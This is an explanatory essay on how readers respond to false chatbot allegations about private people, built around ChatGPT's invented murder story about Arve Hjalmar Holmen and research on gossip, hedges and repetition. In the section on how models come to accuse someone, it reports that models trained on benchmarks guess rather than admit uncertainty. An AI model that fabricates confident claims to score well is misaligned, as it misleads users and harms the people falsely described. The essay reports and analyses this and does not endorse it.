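# How readers update on AI-generated claims about named private individuals

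## What is at issue when a chatbot accuses an ordinary person?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text which words tend to follow which. They sometimes state something false as if it were fact, which is usually called a hallucination. Many hallucinations concern dates, citations or the plots of novels. Some concern people, and a few of those are allegations, statements (true or false) that a named person did something criminal, immoral or shameful. Psychologists have long studied how far readers believe allegations made by other people and whether a later correction repairs the damage. There is much less research on allegations made by machines, and even less on those about private individuals, people who have no public role and whom most readers know nothing about beforehand.

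### The Holmen complaint

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a father of three sons from Trondheim, Norway, is a private individual who has never held public office or been accused of a crime. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it produced the false claim that a court had jailed him for 21 years for murdering two of his sons and attempting to murder the third. On 20 March 2025, the Vienna privacy group noyb filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority against OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

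The falsehood came mixed with true details. According to noyb's complaint (2025), the story correctly gave Holmen's home town and the number and sex of his children, and the age gap between the two boys in the story was close to a real one. These details would mean nothing to a stranger, but a neighbour would recognise the family and might reasonably take the match as a sign that the system had some information about Holmen. In noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), the press release that accompanied the complaint, Holmen worried that some people think "there is no smoke without fire".

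European data protection law requires companies to keep the personal data they process accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct errors. On that basis, noyb wanted the authority to make OpenAI delete the output, adjust the model to give accurate results about Holmen, restrict the use of his data in the meantime, and notify everyone who had received the output. It also suggested a fine. Holmen had already written to OpenAI and received a template answer. In an earlier case about a public figure's date of birth, OpenAI had told noyb that it could not correct such data, only block it on certain prompts.

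The complaint has made little progress. In it, noyb argued that Norway should handle the matter because OpenAI's small Dublin office mostly employed sales staff and had no real say over ChatGPT. Ireland's Data Protection Commission became the lead authority anyway. noyb still listed the case as pending in November 2026, twenty months after filing, and the last event in its log dates from June 2025. It is also unsettled whether an invented statement about someone counts as personal data. Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, an analysis from October 2026, argues that this depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. The legal question therefore depends partly on how readers interpret the text.

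The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that noyb had released only a screenshot of the answer, not the whole conversation. Holmen had earlier asked about his brother and had other exchanges in the same chat, so the true details in the story may have come from something he typed. Noyb said that the chatbot's memory of past conversations was off and that the false answer could be reproduced from other accounts, but it shared no evidence from those accounts, and The Decoder could not get ChatGPT or four rival chatbots to make the claim. This leaves open how the system got his family roughly right, but it doesn't cast doubt on Holmen's innocence. ChatGPT has since stopped producing the story, which noyb attributes to a newer version that searches the web when someone asks about a person.

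### How a model comes to accuse someone

OpenAI has explained, in a description that noyb quoted against it, that a model learns how words tend to appear in context and then repeatedly predicts the next most likely word. A question like "Who is X?" calls for a short biography, and the model can supply one even if its training text held nothing about X. The answer about Holmen opened by calling him a Norwegian "who gained attention due to a tragic event". The natural way to continue from that opening is to describe an event, and when an otherwise unknown person appears in the news, the event is often a crime or an accident. This account of the answer is a guess, and nobody outside OpenAI can check it. But it fits Jansen's more general point that a hallucination is newly generated content and not a copy of a bad record in the training data, which means there may be no such record to find and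 delete.

According to OpenAI, models guess instead of saying they have no information partly because of how developers grade them. In a September 2025 post that Futurism quoted, the company wrote that most tests measure performance in a way that "encourages guessing rather than honesty about uncertainty". A model that doesn't know someone's birthday can score only by guessing, which will occasionally produce the right answer.

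A model can make a false allegation by inventing a biography, but it can also merge two people who share a name, so that one man's conviction appears in another's biography. A later answer about Holmen shows the remedy for such mergers. When reporters put the same question to ChatGPT for Neowin's article *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb*, it returned several people called Arve Holmen with links to Norwegian businesses, along with a statement that it was unclear whether they were related or the same person.

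The model can also have the right person and the right crime but the wrong role. heise online, in *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, described a long-serving court reporter whom a chatbot falsely presented as the culprit in cases he had covered. His name had appeared alongside those crimes in print many times because he wrote the articles. Witnesses, victims and lawyers are exposed to the same error. Readers cannot distinguish these origins, because the text is equally fluent in each case, but its value as evidence varies a good deal depending on the origin.

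### How often it happens

Nobody appears to have published a rate for false allegations against private individuals. The tests that exist come at it from various distances.

The test most directly about people is OpenAI's PersonQA, which asks about people for whom public facts exist and measures how often a model's answers contain false statements. In April 2025 OpenAI reported a rate of 33% for its o3 model and 48% for the smaller o4-mini. Those models are now old, and neither of OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.6 (the documents it publishes about the model's safety tests) gives a PersonQA figure. For the July card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), testers reran conversations that users had flagged as containing a factual error, then counted how often the new model made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. The largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made slightly fewer errors than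 its predecessor and repeated the flagged ones significantly less often. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, reports results on conversations heavy in factual claims, conversations that users had flagged, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. It measures the share of individual claims that were false and the share of answers with at least one false claim, and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cut error rates by roughly 60% on all three sets of prompts compared with the model it replaced.

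That is a real improvement, but it is hard to generalize to someone like Holmen. OpenAI chose the prompts to be difficult and warns that the figures do not reflect how often errors occur in ordinary use. The grader was a language model with web access, which can catch a wrong dosage by looking it up but will find no evidence for or against a claim that an unknown person once stole from an employer.

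A model has almost no facts about a private individual beyond a name, so the more telling figure is what it does when it lacks the answer. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 expert-level questions in fields such as law, health and engineering, measures this with a "hallucination rate". Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, this is the share on which it gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, answered 57% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 86%, so it gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions (86% of the remaining 43%). Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported that a then unreleased Google model had a rate of 4.2%, the lowest among models with at least 45% of answers correct. On the same definition, that means wrong answers to under 2.5% of all questions. The two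 models differ so much that a general statement about how often "AI" makes things up when it lacks the answer is close to useless without the model's name.

*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested 23 models on more than 60,000 fictitious terms and entities built from real concepts. The average hallucination rate was as high as 86.7% in some cases, and even leading models failed to abstain, especially when the wording of the question took for granted that the thing existed. Jung and Gonen also found that the test can stand in for rare concepts that do exist, which is roughly the position of a private individual. The finding about wording seems the most relevant here, because a suspicious employer or an ex-partner is quite likely to ask "What was X convicted of?" That question presumes a conviction, while "Who is X?" presumes only that there is something to tell.

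Even a good test of this kind on real but obscure people would count every false statement, and most false statements about a person, such as a wrong job or birthplace, are not allegations. The share that are allegations is unknown.

### Why a private individual is different

A chatbot's false claims about a public figure, such as a head of government, do harm, but they meet resistance. Readers already have a settled opinion of the person, journalists have an interest in checking the claims, and the person's staff will deny them the same day.

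When a chatbot accuses a private individual, the allegation may be the first and only thing the reader has learned about that person, so the reader's impression forms around it. The reader also has little to check it against. A search for the name may return a phone listing and a photograph of a football team, neither of which helps establish whether the person once committed fraud.

A rumour in a town tends to reach its subject eventually, but a chatbot's answer appears in one person's private window, and the accused learns of it only if that person mentions it. Holmen found out because he asked about himself. Had a landlord or prospective employer asked instead, he would very likely have heard nothing beyond a polite refusal, and there would have been no complaint or correction. This is why noyb's request that OpenAI notify the recipients of the output matters, because a retraction (a later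 statement that an earlier claim was false) can only work on people who receive it.

### How far a reader ought to move

To judge whether readers believe an allegation too readily, one needs some idea of how far they ought to believe it. Bayes' rule gives a standard. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1% chance that a stranger has committed some offence. Those are odds of 1 to 99. The reader then sees an allegation from a source whose allegations are 20 times likelier to appear when they are true. The odds become 20 to 99, which is a probability of 20/119, or about 17%. So even a fairly good source should leave this reader thinking the stranger is probably innocent. (For a grave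 crime 1% is far too high a starting point. If one person in a million has done such a thing, the same allegation takes the reader to about one in 50,000.)

If the allegation is then retracted, and a retraction is four times likelier when the allegation is false than when it is true, the odds fall from 20 to 99 to 5 to 99, or about 5%. People also retract true allegations, under legal threat or out of kindness, so the retraction is weaker evidence than the allegation was and doesn't bring the reader back to 1%. To do that, it would have to be 20 times likelier when the allegation is false. Psychologists call a claim's effect on people's reasoning after its retraction the continued influence effect, and the arithmetic shows that some lingering suspicion can be rational. Even a 5% chance matters in practice, because a landlord with ten applicants can just pick another one.

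The chatbot's answer about Holmen is different. If a model has no data about someone and makes up a biography, it is as likely to invent the crime for a guilty person as for an innocent one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the story is not evidence of guilt. A reader who put the probability of guilt at 1% (odds of 1 to 99) before reading it should still put it at 1% afterward, despite details such as the length of the sentence and the public outcry.

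The same chatbot's allegation can be evidence against one person and no evidence against another. Suppose, with made-up figures, that for people with some press coverage a chatbot reports a true conviction 20% of the time, and that when it does not, or when there is none to report, it invents a conviction for one person in 100. The allegation then appears with probability 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.01) = 0.208 if it is true and 0.01 if it is false, a ratio of about 21. For a person on whom the model has no data, the 20% drops to zero, so the allegation appears with probability 0.01 either way and the ratio is 1. The two answers would read alike. Correct details about someone's home town or children are some evidence that the system had information about the person, or that the user had typed it in earlier, but they do not show that the claim about the crime came from the same place.

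A mistaken merger or a swapped role falls somewhere in between, because the text is based on a real crime. Whether the ratio for the person named is much above 1 depends on how often the model attributes such crimes to the wrong person.

Checking helps more with some allegations than with others. A murder trial leaves newspaper reports. If a search would find them 95% of the time when the story is true, and finds nothing when it is false, then an empty search has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 and takes the reader from 17% back to 1%. If the allegation is that someone cheated a business partner, the reader would expect an empty search whether or not it is true, and so stays at 17%. The less serious allegation may therefore be harder to dispel.

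How a retraction should change readers' beliefs also depends on whether the company explains the error. If it announces only that the claim was false, readers have one more piece of evidence to weigh against the claim, as in the example above. If it explains that its system had no data on the person and made the story up, and readers believe the explanation, they should return to what they believed before they read the claim, because the claim was never evidence.

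### The standard experiment

To study how readers respond, researchers mostly assign participants at random to three groups. One group reads an allegation about a person, a second reads the same allegation and then a retraction, and a third, the control condition, reads about the person but never sees the allegation. Everyone then answers the same questions. Some are about belief, such as whether the person did it or how likely that is. Others are about the person impression, an overall judgment of someone that researchers usually measure as a rating of likability or morality.

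If the control group rates the person's morality at an average of 5 out of 7, the allegation group at 3, and the group that also read the retraction at 4.5, then the allegation lowered the rating by 2 points, the retraction restored 1.5, and half a point of harm remains. This calculation requires all three groups. Without the control group, a researcher would see ratings rise from 3 to 4.5 and could easily report that the retraction worked, unable to tell that some of the harm remained.

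The design suits this question fairly well because the researchers often invent the person in the story, so participants know nothing about him beforehand, which is the definition of a private individual. However, participants will never have to hire him, rent to him or live next door to him, so they may give him more benefit of the doubt than they would give a tenant.

The half-point gap may not all be error. By the arithmetic above, a rational reader who trusted the original source and found the retraction only fairly convincing would also end up a little below the control group. The gap is clearly an error when participants accept that someone invented the allegation and still rate the person lower. How much of a measured gap is error therefore depends on what the researchers told participants about the allegation's origin and whether participants believed them.

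## How far does a rumor sway people who know it is doubtful?

Most people who use chatbots have heard that the answers can be wrong, so they may doubt an allegation in one from the start. Tabloid readers and people who hear office gossip may have similar doubts, and psychologists have measured how far these doubts protect the person accused. That research concerns accusations made by people, and it provides a baseline for judging the effect of accusations made by machines.

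### Accusations marked "allegedly"

Baum, Rabovsky and colleagues (2018), in *Clear judgments based on unclear evidence*, ran two experiments using strangers' faces. In the first, 32 people looked at photographs of 64 strangers and heard a sentence about each one. Half the sentences were neutral and served as a control, such as one saying that the woman had shown a customer the new collection. A quarter stated an accusation as fact, such as "He bullied his apprentice". The last quarter made the same kind of accusation with a qualifier like "allegedly", "supposedly" or "people say". Some accusations were as serious as drowning a baby. The researchers rotated the sentences among the faces across participants, so a face's looks could not explain the results. They also included some celebrities to give the impression that everyone in the photographs was real.

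Participants heard each sentence six times, took a break, and then rated how likable each person seemed, as they had done before hearing anything. In a separate task they pressed a button to judge each person "negative" or "neutral" based on what they had learned. The second experiment, with 24 new participants and 24 strangers' faces, added favourable claims, such as that a man had rescued refugees.

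To check that people understood the qualifiers, the researchers had a separate group of 38 people rate the sentences for trustworthiness in the first experiment. In the second, the participants rated the sentences themselves.

| | Accusation as fact | Accusation as gossip | Neutral sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | | | |
| Trustworthiness of the claim (1 to 11) | 6.65 | 5.70 | not rated |
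| Likability of the person (1 to 5) | 1.82 | 1.84 | 3.38 |
| Share of "negative" judgments | 95% | 93% | 7% |
| **Experiment 2** | | | |
| Trustworthiness of the claim (1 to 11) | 7.70 | 6.45 | not compared |
| Likability of the person (1 to 5) | 2.16 | 2.16 | 3.29 |
| Share of "negative" judgments | 92% | 92% | 4% |

People trusted the gossip less than the facts, but they disliked its targets just as much. They also judged the targets about as quickly in the first experiment, taking an average of 785 milliseconds for the targets of gossip and 777 for the targets of facts.

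People may be swayed by doubtful claims out of caution, since it could make sense to avoid a stranger who may be dangerous even on thin evidence. Baum and colleagues included the favourable claims to test this, because hearing that a man may have rescued refugees gives no reason for caution. Participants found people described with doubtful praise about as likable as those whose praise was stated as fact (3.68 against 3.79), so caution about threats can't be the whole explanation.

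The researchers also recorded brain activity through electrodes on the scalp while participants judged the faces, focusing on two signals. The early posterior negativity is a voltage change towards the back of the head about 200 to 300 milliseconds after a face appears, and researchers associate it with a fast, reflexive reaction to something emotional. The late positive potential comes at about 400 to 600 milliseconds and is associated with slower evaluation. Earlier studies had found that it shrinks when people learn that an unpleasant scene is fictitious, so Baum and colleagues expected "allegedly" to reduce the late signal but not the early one.

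In both experiments, the late signal was larger for accused people than for the neutral faces and did not differ detectably between facts and gossip. The early signal hardly responded to the accusations, so the idea of a reflexive first stage remains largely untested. The late signal makes it less likely that participants were just pressing the button they thought the researchers wanted, though it doesn't measure belief.

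### How much discount was there to find?

A difficulty with these experiments is that the qualifiers lowered trust by only about one point on an 11-point scale. People who took full account of this small drop would still have disliked the targets of gossip nearly as much as they would have without the qualifiers.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the size. In the first experiment, trust in the gossip was about 17% lower than trust in the facts, counting from the bottom of the scale. Accusations stated as fact lowered likability by 1.56 points compared with the neutral faces. If gossip had done 17% less damage, its targets would have scored about 2.08. Their actual score was 1.84, with a 95% confidence interval that ended at 1.98, so the data just about rule out a proportional discount. The same calculation for the second experiment predicts 2.37, and there the interval reached 2.40. That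 experiment was too small to tell a proportional discount from none. (A trust rating is not a probability, so none of this is exact.)

The researchers' own check on the button presses also gave mixed results. They calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The first experiment gave 1.3, which is almost no evidence either way. The second gave 4.6 in favour of no difference between negative facts and negative gossip, which is moderate evidence. It seems safe to conclude that "allegedly" falls far short of cancelling an accusation, though it may still weaken it slightly.

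### Headlines from a distrusted newspaper

A follow-up study used a much larger difference in trust. Baum and Abdel Rahman (2020), in *Emotional news affects social judgments independent of perceived media credibility*, showed 30 people headlines about 24 strangers on what looked like the websites of well-known German news outlets. Half of the strangers appeared on sites that a separate group had rated as highly credible, such as *Tagesschau* and *Zeit Online*, and half on sites with poor ratings, such as *Bild* and *Gala*. On a scale from −3 to 3, the trusted outlets averaged 1.77 and the distrusted ones −1.64. The participants agreed with those ratings when the researchers asked them at the end. (The researchers had replaced two people who trusted all the outlets equally.)

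Each page appeared five times, with everything blurred except the outlet's logo, the face and the headline. Participants later saw the faces alone and judged each person on a five-point scale from negative to positive. Negative headlines made these judgments much harsher, by 8.35 log-odds units for trusted outlets and 8.06 for distrusted ones. Log-odds are a statistical scale on which zero would mean no effect. Given the uncertainty around the difference, the effect of distrusted headlines could have been up to about 30% weaker on that scale, but not zero.

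The late brain signal was somewhat larger for negative headlines from trusted outlets than from distrusted ones, but the difference could easily be chance. The early signal tended to show the opposite pattern, with a clear reaction only to negative headlines from distrusted outlets. Baum and Abdel Rahman speculate that disreputable gossip may be more exciting. But they hadn't predicted this pattern, and the difference between outlets narrowly missed statistical significance, so it is best treated as a question for further study.

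Participants probably noticed the logos, since 12 people in a separate eye-tracking test looked at the logo for an average of 0.9 seconds per face. The same pattern also appeared in the first judgments alone, before 20 further repetitions of the task could have pushed people towards the content and away from the source.

A more serious problem is that participants rated the outlets, not the headlines. Someone can distrust *Bild* and still assume that it wouldn't invent a story about an unknown man. In interviews afterwards, 27 of 29 participants expressed no doubt that the reports were authentic. So the study shows that distrust of a newspaper does little to protect the people it writes about, but not what happens when readers disbelieve the particular story.

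Participants in both studies were also told to judge people by the information they had learned, and someone who follows that instruction will rate an accused man as bad. But the likability ratings came without that instruction and showed the same pattern. The samples were small and mostly women in their twenties, all three experiments came from one research group, and no participant had to make a decision with consequences for themselves or the accused. Baum and colleagues suggest that people might take more notice of doubts when they know the target or when something depends on their judgment.

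### Gossip from people one knows

Everyday gossip involves acquaintances and real consequences. In *Gossip and reputation in everyday life* (2021), Dores Cruz, Thielmann and colleagues sent 309 Dutch adults four text messages a day for ten days. Each message linked to a short survey asking whether they had recently shared or received information about an absent person. The researchers never used the word "gossip", to avoid putting people off. Participants made 5,284 reports, of which 2,768 concerned gossip they had received.

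Participants believed nearly all the gossip they received. They rated it 6.37 on average, on a scale from 1 ("definitely false") to 7 ("definitely true"), and gave 63% of it the top score.

Listeners were only slightly warier when the speaker had something to gain by harming the target. Belief fell by 0.05 of a point for each step up a seven-step scale of conflict between the speaker's interests and the target's, a difference of 0.3 from one end to the other. A conflict between the speaker and the listener had about twice the effect, which is still very small. The number of people who had passed on the same story made no detectable difference, although experiments on repetition suggest that it should.

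This doesn't prove people are gullible, because nobody knows how much of the gossip was true. Three quarters of the reports involved first-hand experience, and participants mostly gossiped with people they were close to. A friend who describes what she saw yesterday is a good source, so a score above 6 may be about right. Much of the gossip was also harmless. About 36% of all reports were negative, and only 15% were about someone breaking a social norm or rule. Participants may also have left out gossip they thought was false.

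The diary study does not closely match the case of a private individual whom the reader has never met, so it is useful mainly for showing people's habits. In ordinary life, people accept most of what they hear about others and discount it only slightly for the speaker's possible motives. A chatbot has no grudge against the person it describes, so a reader who looks for a motive will find no reason for suspicion, even though the real risk is that the system made the story up.

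### Questions and denials

A text can also harm someone without asserting anything against them. The psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues (1981) showed people newspaper headlines about named individuals. According to *There was not, they did not*, a study of how negation can create false memories, some headlines stated that a man had links with the Mafia, some asked whether he had, some said that he had not, and others were neutral. Both the question and the denial left readers with a worse impression of the man than a neutral headline did.

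Later summaries of the experiment differ on how much damage innuendo does. *There was not, they did not* suggests that questions and denials may do as much damage as a direct accusation. *The Future of Action Video Games in Psychological Research and Application*, which discusses the experiment in relation to headlines suggesting that games may be harmful, says that innuendo had almost as much effect as an accusation and that a disreputable source reduced this effect only slightly. The finding about disreputable sources fits well with what Baum and Abdel Rahman found about distrusted newspapers almost forty years later.

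The same article defines innuendo as a statement combined with a qualifier, and the innuendo effect as the qualifier having little or no influence. By that definition, "He allegedly bullied his apprentice" is also an innuendo, and the gossip experiments are a modern version of the headline study.

Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, argued that a leading question can count against the person it is about because observers rely on the ordinary rules of conversation. People don't usually ask a leading question without some reason, so those who overhear it infer that the questioner has evidence, and they treat the question itself as a kind of evidence. A denial can work the same way. Newspapers don't report that a randomly chosen person has no links with the Mafia, so a headline saying this about someone suggests that somebody suspected such links.

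This inference is often reasonable when a person is speaking, so some of the damage may be rational updating. It fails when no evidence or suspicion prompted the statement. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a neighbour and the answer includes "There is no evidence that he was involved in fraud." That is a fair reply if the user asked about fraud, but if the user only asked who the neighbour was, it introduces a suspicion that nobody held, and a careful reader might well wonder where it came from.

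### Why a bad deed counts for so much

The accusations in all of these experiments concerned moral character. *The boundary conditions of the liking bias in moral character judgments* reviews evidence that moral traits affect the overall impression of a person more than competence or warmth does, and that people look for information about morality first. In *A beautiful face is good when we're judged by others* (2024), participants judged people more negatively after learning something bad about them, however attractive the face.

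Reports of bad deeds also affect readers' judgments more than reports of good ones. In the second gossip experiment, accusations stated as fact lowered likability by 1.13 points compared with neutral sentences, while favourable facts raised it by only 0.50. In the newspaper study, the corresponding figures were 1.52 and 0.78.

The usual explanation is that bad deeds are more diagnostic, because bad people often behave well but good people rarely do something terrible. *Beliefs about bad people are volatile* (Siegel, Mathys and colleagues, 2018) summarizes this explanation and then complicates it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 80% of honest people and 40% of dishonest people would return a lost wallet. Returning one then doubles the odds of honesty. Suppose also that 20% of dishonest people and 1% of honest people would cheat a business partner. Cheating then multiplies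 the odds of dishonesty by 20. If each act is independent evidence, a person who had cheated once would have to return more than four wallets to get back to even odds.

So giving a known theft more weight than a known kindness is not irrational. But if the theft may not have happened, it should get less weight the less likely it is, and participants in the gossip experiments made little or no such adjustment. Diagnosticity can explain why an accusation is powerful, but it doesn't explain why doubt weakens it so little.

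*The devil effect triggered by sexual crimes* (2025) found that a few keywords combining sex and children were enough to evoke an extremely negative picture of a criminal case, including violence and a desire for harsh punishment. Keywords combining children and violence produced much more varied reactions. Readers who knew little about a case also relied on these ready-made pictures to form an impression of it, which puts a private individual linked to such a crime at a disadvantage.

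### Bad impressions are easier to revise

Siegel and colleagues reported more encouraging results. Their participants repeatedly predicted whether two people, the "deciders", would give a stranger painful electric shocks in return for money. A computer model generated the deciders' choices. The bad decider would inflict an extra shock for about £0.43, while the good one required £2.40. Participants learned whether each prediction was right, and regularly rated the decider's character and how uncertain they were about it.

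Participants easily told the good decider from the bad one, but they were less certain about the bad one. In one study of 163 people, they entrusted the good decider with about twice as much money, and their average uncertainty rating was 33 for the bad decider and 24 for the good one. The researchers had matched the two sets of choices so that an ideal reasoner would learn equally fast about both, which means the difference in certainty came from the participants and not from the evidence. When other participants predicted basketball scores, which depend on skill rather than morals, they were no less certain about weak players than about strong ones.

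In a further study of 364 people, the decider's behaviour changed halfway through. When it improved, participants revised their opinion more for a decider who had started out bad than for one who had started out good. Siegel and colleagues think this readiness to revise a bad opinion may help people forgive and avoid losing a useful relationship over a mistaken first impression. Siegel and Molly Crockett, who had both worked on the original study, later worked with new colleagues and again found that people were more uncertain about the bad decider. *Exposure to violence affects the development of moral impressions and trust behavior* (2019) reports this effect among imprisoned men. *A Computational Phenotype of Disrupted Moral Inference in Borderline Personality Disorder* (2020) also reports it, but finds it much weaker in people with borderline personality disorder.

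These results are compatible with the gossip experiments, because a very negative impression can still be open to change, and Baum's participants never received later information that might have changed theirs. But the evidence for easy revision has limits. The wrongs were mild, and Siegel and colleagues say it is unclear whether the finding extends to assault, rape or murder, the kind of crime in the false story about Holmen. In their own study, bad news still changed ratings more than good news did, by about 22 points when a decider's behaviour got worse and 11 when it improved.

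People also need new evidence to revise an impression. The participants got it by watching the decider make one choice after another. An employer who rejects an applicant after reading an allegation sees no more of that applicant's behaviour, however tentative the bad impression was.

### What a hedge does

Journalists write "allegedly" partly for legal reasons, to avoid defaming someone who may be innocent. Baum and colleagues point out that the word's value as a protection is questionable if it doesn't affect how readers judge the person. It may do more for the writer, who can point to it if the claim turns out to be false.

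Giardini, Fitneva and Tamm (2019), in *Someone told me*, asked 750 speakers of English, Italian, Estonian and Turkish to imagine that they had found out something useful, such as which of two nurseries was better, and that an acquaintance or friend then asked them about it. Participants chose between true and false answers, which they could present either as their own knowledge or as hearsay. About nine in ten gave a true answer, but those who lied were likely to present the lie as hearsay. Hedging a claim with "someone told me" should therefore make a listener more suspicious, at least when the speaker was in a position to know.

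Participants in the gossip experiments drew that conclusion when they rated the sentences, but it didn't carry over to their judgments of the people described. Baum and colleagues can't decide between two explanations. People may have ignored the qualifier when they first heard it, or they may have remembered the bullying and forgotten the "allegedly". The trust ratings don't settle this, because participants in the second experiment reread each sentence, including the qualifier, before rating it. Their ratings show that they understood the word, but not that they had it in mind when they judged the face. *The influence of fake news on face-trait learning* gives some support to forgetting. Its participants saw social media posts about unfamiliar people, some tagged as disputed, and were later only slightly more confident that a post had been tagged when it had been than when it hadn't.

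If readers forget a hedge such as "allegedly", a reminder at the moment of decision could help, but it would probably achieve little if they take the hedge in and disregard it. The same uncertainty applies to the standing disclaimers under a chatbot's answers, which are further from the claim than a hedge within the sentence.

A hedge meant to make a sentence more cautious can also add a second false claim when a language model writes it. "He allegedly bullied his apprentice" asserts very little about the man, but it implies that somebody has accused him. When a journalist writes it, there is normally a complaint or a witness behind the word. If a model has invented the bullying, it has invented the accuser as well.

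## Does repetition make an accusation more believable?

Participants in the gossip and newspaper experiments encountered each accusation five or six times before they judged the accused. The repetition may have made the accusations more convincing as well as easier to remember, but neither study can show this, because each repeated all its claims equally often. Experiments that varied the number of repetitions, mostly with trivia rather than accusations, have found that people judge repeated statements to be truer than new ones. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

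### How familiarity passes for truth

The usual explanation is that readers have to work out what a statement means the first time they see it, but take it in faster and with less effort when it is repeated. If they then have to decide whether it is true, this ease, which psychologists call processing fluency, feels like a sign that it is.

Relying on fluency is reasonable, since Hassan and Barber (2021) point out in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* that fluency and truth often go together in the real world, so people learn to treat fluency as a sign of truth. The habit misleads them when a statement is easy to process for some other reason. In experiments that Hassan and Barber cite, people rated statements as truer simply because the font was easy to read or the speaker was easy to understand. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) report in *Systematic review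 and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* that the effect can reverse in people who have come to associate ease with falsehood, which suggests that the habit is learned.

A newer explanation, compatible with the first, is that a statement seems true when its parts fit together in memory, and each repetition strengthens the connection between them. A false accusation against a private individual connects an unfamiliar name with a crime that is already meaningful to the reader. It is unclear whether this makes repetition more or less effective than it is for trivia.

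In the first experiment, in 1977, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino asked people to rate the truth of plausible statements in three sessions. Some were true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and some false ("The capybara is the largest of the marsupials"). According to *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a later study of how repetition affects opinions, the second and third sessions took place two and four weeks after the first. Some statements appeared in all three sessions, mixed with new ones. People rated these repeated statements as more likely to be true from session to session, and the ratings rose as much for false statements as for true ones.

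*Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* describes an older survey by Allport and Lepkin, which found that people were more likely to believe rumours they had heard before. Rumours are closer to accusations, but a survey cannot rule out that believable rumours spread further.

### How large the effect is

Ye and colleagues combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies had reported larger effects than big ones, which often means that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. After correcting for this, they estimated that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement would be higher than one of a new statement about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. An earlier meta-analysis had estimated the increase at 0.53 standard deviations.

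The estimate for news headlines was only 0.17, perhaps because readers are more careful with anything that looks like a social media post. An accusation is more like a headline than like a fact about lithium, so the lower figure is probably the better guide. But a chatbot's answer often looks more like an encyclopedia entry than a post, so it may not prompt the same caution.

Repetition has less effect on people who judge whether a statement is true when they first read it. When researchers asked participants to do this, the later effect of repetition was just 0.10 and might have been zero, compared with 0.47 when participants simply read the statements. Someone who looks up a prospective tenant and immediately asks whether an allegation is true may therefore be fairly well protected, unlike someone who comes across it while looking for something else.

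Clear signs of falsehood at the first reading even reversed the effect of repetition, making repeated statements seem slightly less true than new ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The signs included immediate feedback, an unreliable source and phrases like "it is unlikely that", all of which give a reader more information than "allegedly" does.

### The second encounter counts most

Most studies repeat a statement only a few times. Hassan and Barber used up to 9 repetitions in one experiment and up to 27 in another. Participants first rated how interesting they found statements about obscure facts, such as the length of a giraffe's pregnancy. A week later, they rated the truth of those statements and of new ones on a scale from 1 to 6.

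| Earlier viewings | Experiment 1 (51 people) | Experiment 2 (57 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | not tested |
| 5 | 4.49 | not tested |
| 7 | 4.49 | not tested |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | not tested | 4.72 |
| 27 | not tested | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, a single earlier viewing raised the rating by 0.62 points, and the next 26 viewings together added another 0.61. Hassan and Barber describe the curve as logarithmic:

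rating = a + b × ln(n + 1)

Here n is the number of earlier viewings, and each doubling of n + 1 adds the same amount. A rough fit to the five averages from the second experiment gives a = 3.84 and b = 0.33, or about 0.23 points per doubling. The first viewing, which doubles n + 1 from 1 to 2, added nearly three times that, so the curve starts more steeply than the logarithmic fit. The experiment found no further significant gain beyond nine viewings.

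If allegations behave like this, a user who reads one in a chatbot's answer and again in the reply to a follow-up question has already experienced much of the effect of repetition on belief. Twenty more repetitions would affect that user's belief less than the second one did, and they would do far more harm if they reached twenty new people instead.

All the facts in these experiments were true, plausible and of no consequence to anyone. Hassan and Barber also review a study by DiFonzo and colleagues that used rumours within a story. Belief in the rumours also rose by smaller and smaller amounts over as many as nine repetitions, but the study used only one rumour for each number of repetitions, so the result is shaky.

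Repetition can also lower belief in a claim. In a study by Koch and Zerback, people read a newspaper interview in which the founder of a microcredit scheme stated up to seven times that such loans had reduced poverty. Repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect that he was trying to persuade them, which lowered their belief again. An ex-partner who repeats the same accusation in every post may well arouse the same suspicion. A chatbot has no obvious reason to persuade anyone of a stranger's guilt, so its repetitions may arouse less.

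### Are grave accusations too implausible to benefit?

The evidence suggests that repetition can make even an extreme accusation more believable, such as a claim that a given stranger killed his children, which few readers would initially think likely. Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019), in *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements*, tested statements ranging from very implausible to very plausible. Repetition increased belief at every level of plausibility, although the gain was largest for ambiguous statements.

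They argue that this peak in the middle comes from the way researchers measure belief. Suppose each statement has an underlying plausibility that varies somewhat from one judgment to the next, and people answer "true" whenever it exceeds a threshold. Repetition then raises the plausibility of every statement by the same small amount. For an ambiguous statement, many judgments are just below the threshold, so the increase is enough to change them to "true". For an absurd statement, hardly any judgments are close enough for the increase to change the answer.

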